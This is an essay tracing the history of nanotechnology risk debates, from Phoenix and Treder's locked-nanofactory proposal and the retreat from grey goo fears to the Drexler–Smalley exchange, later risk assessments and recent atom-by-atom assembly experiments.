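Phoenix and Treder took the idea that a factory could replace free-floating assemblers from Drexler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a popular account from 1991 in which he already compared the assembler to the factory robots of the 1980s. He now described it as a computer-controlled arm moving molecular tools, each one like "a single-shot stapler or rivet gun". In the factory design of *Nanosystems* (1992), such arms stand beside conveyor belts. Each arm does one specialised job on a part before the belt carries the part to the next arm, and thousands of arms would fit into a cubic micron.

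Phoenix and Treder credited Drexler, describing the design as one "analyzed by Drexler and others in the field". They added the lock and the plan to give everyone a locked factory. When Drexler returned to the subject with Phoenix in 2004, he included the factory but not the lock.

### Two versions of the paper

In January 2003, Phoenix and Treder had not fully abandoned the idea of the assembler. Their original wording survives in the edited version on KurzweilAI.net, where they called grey goo one of the most famous risks of the technology and wrote that an assembler able to live outdoors and feed on living matter "could eventually devour the biosphere". By December they described the hazard as "now considered unlikely, but still possible", and the worst they said it could do was "severely damage the environment". They also changed their term for the machines inside the factory from assemblers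 to "assemblers—now called fabricators". A journal printed a near-copy of the paper under another name in 2013, with the January wording on all these points.

The new vocabulary made the paper harder to misread, since "assembler" still suggested the robot Drexler described in 1986. The argument stayed the same. In both versions, Phoenix and Treder warned that a saboteur might release a self-copying robot and claimed that effective restrictions would remove the risk.

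Phoenix and Treder's organisation, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), took a firmer line in *Gray Goo Is A Small Issue* (2003). It released this press statement on 14 December, the day *The New York Times Magazine* ran an article called "The Gray Goo Problem". CRN argued that a runaway robot would have to do more than copy itself. It would have to survive outdoors, move around, and turn whatever it found into raw materials and power. It would also need a fairly large computer to hold its own blueprint. A factory needs none of the outdoor abilities, so CRN concluded that molecular manufacturing "poses no risk of producing gray goo by accident at any point".

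"No risk" is stronger than "unlikely, but still possible", which Phoenix and Treder wrote in the same month. The two statements agree only if the remaining possibility is that someone builds such a machine deliberately. CRN accepted that possibility because the laws of physics did not seem to rule out such a machine. It proposed updating Drexler's old warning about accidents to say that nobody could risk "criminally irresponsible misuse of powerful technologies". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* has a nearly identical passage that adds a concern about hobbyists. The number of computer viruses in circulation suggests that some people would release a self-copying machine just for the challenge.

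### *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*

The Institute of Physics published Phoenix and Drexler's article, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, in its journal *Nanotechnology* on 9 June 2004. They wanted to distinguish exponential manufacturing, in which production capacity multiplies because machinery can make more machinery, from the use of machines that copy themselves. Most people had confused the two, and readers of *Engines of Creation* had reasonably assumed that exponential manufacturing required self-copying machines.

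Phoenix and Drexler answered with the example of a blacksmith's tools. A smith can use a hammer, tongs and an anvil to make another set, so the number of tools can grow exponentially. But nobody worries that the tools will multiply out of control, since they do nothing without a smith, iron and a fire. Phoenix and Drexler called equipment of this kind "autoproductive", and kept "self-replicating" for a machine that can copy itself without such help. A nanofactory would be autoproductive because people would have to supply its power, refined chemicals and instructions.

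A runaway machine would have to contain everything that the factory gets from outside and still be small enough to spread. Phoenix and Drexler argued that no manufacturer would want such a machine. According to the Institute of Physics's press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), even the early machines built on the way to a factory would be tools that could not operate by themselves. Phoenix and Drexler therefore called for a ban on building anything like a dangerous self-replicating machine.

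This ban would be much easier to justify than the bans Reynolds had criticised, since it would barely hinder legitimate researchers, but it would be no easier to enforce against someone working in secret. It also covers only machines that copy themselves, and a later Foresight Institute post, *Self replicating machines and risk*, disputes that copying is the right thing to look for. The post compares a full nanofactory, which starts from acetylene, with a simpler machine that only joins ready-made blocks. The simpler machine has perhaps a tenth of the full factory's functions, and an engineer could probably design one entirely out of blocks, so it would be much easier to make self-replicating. Yet it would have to stop as soon as its supply of blocks ran out. Safety depends on how hard the machine's inputs are to get, which is the point that makes the blacksmith comparison relevant.

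The 2004 article differs most from *Safe Utilization* on weapons. Phoenix and Treder had written that there would be no risk of undesirable weapons as long as the restrictions worked. Phoenix and Drexler did not mention an approval system, and wrote that for weapons "there are no simple technical solutions". They expected weapons to be easier to build than runaway replicators and more attractive to investors, so they treated the danger as a matter of military competition and arms control.

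These positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a lock on household factories could not restrain a government that had its own factory. But the earlier paper had presented the lock as the main answer to the most serious risks. The later article, which also carried Phoenix's name, treated weapons as the greater problem and offered no device to solve it.

### What Drexler withdrew

Drexler (2004) gave his own account nine days after the article appeared, in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, a column for *Times Higher Education*. He explained that he had sketched a worst case in 1986 because he feared the public would be so taken with the benefits of nanotechnology that it would ignore the dangers. He had not expected "swarms of self-replicating nanobugs" to become the popular picture of the whole field, or scientists trying to distance themselves from that picture to deny the original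 ideas as well.

Drexler still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without the risks. If he could do it again, he would have chosen a duller name than "grey goo", such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He would also have started talking about desktop factories sooner, so that people would picture a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet.

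Drexler gave up the view that molecular manufacturing needs small self-copying robots, and he stopped treating an accident with them as a leading danger. He had dropped that view of manufacturing long before, since by his account researchers began discarding such robots more than a decade earlier. He still held that a runaway machine is possible. In the column he wrote that runaway replication "is not forbidden by physical law", and in the Institute of Physics's release he said only that nobody could build such a machine with the tools of the day.

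He called the scenario obsolete because nobody would have an incentive to do the difficult engineering. That is convincing for companies, which would have better ways to manufacture things, but less convincing for a saboteur or the sort of person who writes computer viruses. Phoenix himself later thought that someone would probably try.

Drexler eventually returned to something like the lock. GiveWell's June 2015 review of the field, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, reports his suggestion that nanofactories could be designed to make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. This is close to the simplest restriction in *Safe Utilization*, a fixed list of designs, and even closer to Drexler's own limited assemblers of the 1980s. He offered it as protection against unauthorised use, so it again does not address use by governments.

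### How the news travelled

Three organisations announced the 2004 article, each with a different emphasis. Treder (2004), in *Grey Goo in Perspective*, circulated CRN's release, in which Phoenix warned of "an unstable arms race and a devastating war". The Foresight Institute announced that a pioneer "Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators". The Institute of Physics used the heading "slays 'grey goo' myths" and wrote that Drexler's paper "admits" that self-replicating machines are not vital. This wording made a twelve-year-old design sound like a concession. CRN's release was little better, describing the finding as "contrary to previous understanding".

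Newspapers had trouble reconciling the reassurance with the warning. Drexler complained that the *Sydney Morning Herald* reported him as saying there was "nothing to fear from nanotechnology" and, two sentences later, as describing a far more serious danger from weapons.

Britain already had its own grey goo controversy. Prost (2004), in *Nanosciences et nanotechnologies possibilités et incertitudes*, a bulletin from the French embassy in London, recalled the stir Prince Charles caused in 2003. By her second-hand account, he had been reading Crichton's *Prey* and raised the possibility that grey goo might wipe out life on Earth. The editorial *When small is not always beautiful* quotes his July 2004 warning that nanotechnology could "offer similar upsets" to thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused birth defects in the 1960s.

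The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a joint report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, on 29 July 2004, seven weeks after Phoenix and Drexler's article. Its most urgent concern was research into the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles. It covered grey goo in a paragraph and an appendix, which GiveWell reproduces. The paragraph places the fear in "the realm of science fiction" and says Drexler "has since retracted his position", citing his June article with Phoenix.

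That misdescribes the article, in which Drexler still held that a runaway machine could be built. The appendix also describes molecular manufacturing as the work of an independently powered assembler that can make any object, including itself. Phoenix and Drexler had just explained why nobody needed such a machine. The Royal Society's experts therefore rejected a proposal that Drexler had already replaced, and did not examine the factory.

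### Was it possible at all?

Few people responded in print to *Safe Utilization* itself. KurzweilAI.net republished it, but Cascio criticized CRN's general approach to control, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* discusses Phoenix's later factory study. Most critics were responding to CRN, Drexler, or molecular manufacturing as a whole. They seldom discussed the lock because they doubted that the technology it was meant to restrict would ever exist.

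An early example is *Voices from the grass roots call for responsible nano policy*, a Semiconductor Digest report on CRN from May 2003. Phoenix and Treder had still never met. They had begun by exchanging e-mails, and Treder had replied to Phoenix's research on how quickly the technology might arrive with the subject line "Holy hell!" George Whitesides, a chemist at Harvard, dismissed the claim that nanofactories could soon be making products as "nonsense". He thought assemblers would be impossible "for a long time, possibly forever". James Von Ehr, whose company Zyvex was trying to develop the technology, said it was "a decade or more away". CRN wanted the government to fund a feasibility study to settle the matter.

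The best-known dispute followed in December, when *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need tiny fingers to control each atom in a reaction. He said these fingers would be too fat, because they would also be made of atoms, and too sticky, because the atoms they held would stay bonded to them.

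Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would bring whole reactive molecules together, and the atoms in each molecule would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's own molecular machines, also work without fingers.

Smalley responded that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If Drexler meant some enzyme-like chemistry without water, he wrote, Drexler should say what it was.

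Drexler's second letter described the nanofactory as having conveyors and positioning devices but "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Mechanical positioning would serve the purpose of a solvent by bringing the right molecules together and keeping the wrong ones apart. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the engineer would change the conditions or choose something else to build.

Smalley was not persuaded. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, "but most of the time it won't be the reaction you want", and he expected very few reactions to work reliably. He ended by telling Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children". He cited essays on nanotechnology that pupils in a Houston school district had written before he came to speak. Nearly half of the thirty best assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible.

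The move from robots to factories answers this last complaint but not the chemical one. A fabricator bolted to a factory floor has to carry out the same reactions as a free-floating assembler, so the move doesn't make them any more feasible. But Smalley never showed that the reactions must fail. GiveWell found nobody who considered the exchange conclusive. Richard Jones, a physicist and sceptic, did not think Smalley had delivered "the killer blow", and Moriarty said Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of the proposal.

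CRN got a feasibility study of sorts in 2006, when a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the subject at the request of Congress. According to GiveWell, the committee identified no specific errors in Drexler's calculations but declined to rely on them, because nobody could yet predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that such machines would reach. It recommended funding experiments linked to the theory. Drexler told GiveWell that the executive summary omitted this recommendation and that it received little attention.

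### Later assessments of the risk

GiveWell prepared its 2015 review to help the grant-maker Open Philanthropy choose causes. GiveWell found no scientific consensus on whether the technology was feasible. Drexler and Phoenix thought a dangerous form might take as little as ten years with enough money and an agreed plan, while the three other scientists GiveWell interviewed expected it to take longer. Moriarty thought building even small particles atom by atom might take about 30 years, "speaking optimistically". GiveWell ranked grey goo below ordinary weapons, and guessed that the most worrying products would include new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium.

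Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, tried to weigh the good and bad effects across society, from the environment to space travel, without quantifying any of them. They tentatively judged that the technology would do more good than harm, largely because cheap solar panels and machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air might limit climate change.

Umbrello and Baum were also less worried than CRN about war. They pointed out that about ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those ran an open-ended arms race. Cheap precision weapons might even lead governments to give up nuclear ones. They worried more about small groups with large arsenals, but they expected better surveillance to help and noted that few such groups want to destroy the world. That is little reassurance if one group is enough, which is why Phoenix and Treder wanted a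 lock that nobody could break. Umbrello and Baum did agree with Phoenix and Treder that research should go "hand-in-hand with effective governance strategies".

Snodin (2022), in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, tentatively suggested that two or three people should be spending at least half their time on the subject within three years. He gave advanced nanotechnology a 1–2% chance of arriving by 2040 if AI had not transformed the world first, and called this a wild guess. He counted grey goo among the weapons a state might build on purpose, so by then the 1986 scenario of accidental grey goo had almost disappeared from the discussion.

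### The state of the technology

*Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) still places molecular assembly machines in the future. It describes demonstrations on large laboratory instruments first, then microscopic assemblers, then nanoscale ones, and finally huge numbers of them working in parallel. The machines would have to position molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre. Its example of an early product is a cube 10 nanometres wide, with one eight-thousandth the volume of the cube that each fabricator in Phoenix's factory was supposed to make.

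Laboratory demonstrations have begun to test Smalley's objection. When Blue and colleagues pressed a carbon-carrying molecule against bare silicon, the carbon transferred only about half the time. Cowie and colleagues used the same molecule but first coated the silicon with hydrogen, then removed two hydrogen atoms where they wanted the carbon to go. The success rate rose to 93%. They switched off the voltage during the reaction, so the instrument's mechanical force drove it. In 2003 Drexler had recommended changing the conditions in this way when a reaction goes wrong. Smalley was wrong that mechanical positioning could not control a reaction of this kind, but the list of reactions that work is still as short as he predicted.

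Cowie and colleagues have also started to build upwards. They added a second pair of carbon atoms on top of the first, producing a four-carbon chain that nobody had reported on silicon before. Building two such chains side by side took four transfers, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%. If the steps are independent, the whole sequence should work about 70% of the time. Even at the best of these rates, a run of 100 transfers would finish without a mistake only about one time in 20.

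Longer structures will therefore need either much better reactions or a way to repair mistakes. Blue and colleagues have taken a small step towards repair. While removing about ten silicon atoms in sequence, they found that an atom sometimes came loose and stayed on the surface, where they could pick it up with another tool.

All these experiments were done in a vacuum and in extreme cold. Jones wrote in 2008 that if rigid molecular machines could work only under such conditions, their economic importance would be "virtually nil". Even the warmest of the experiments, Blue and colleagues' removal of silicon, took place at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.
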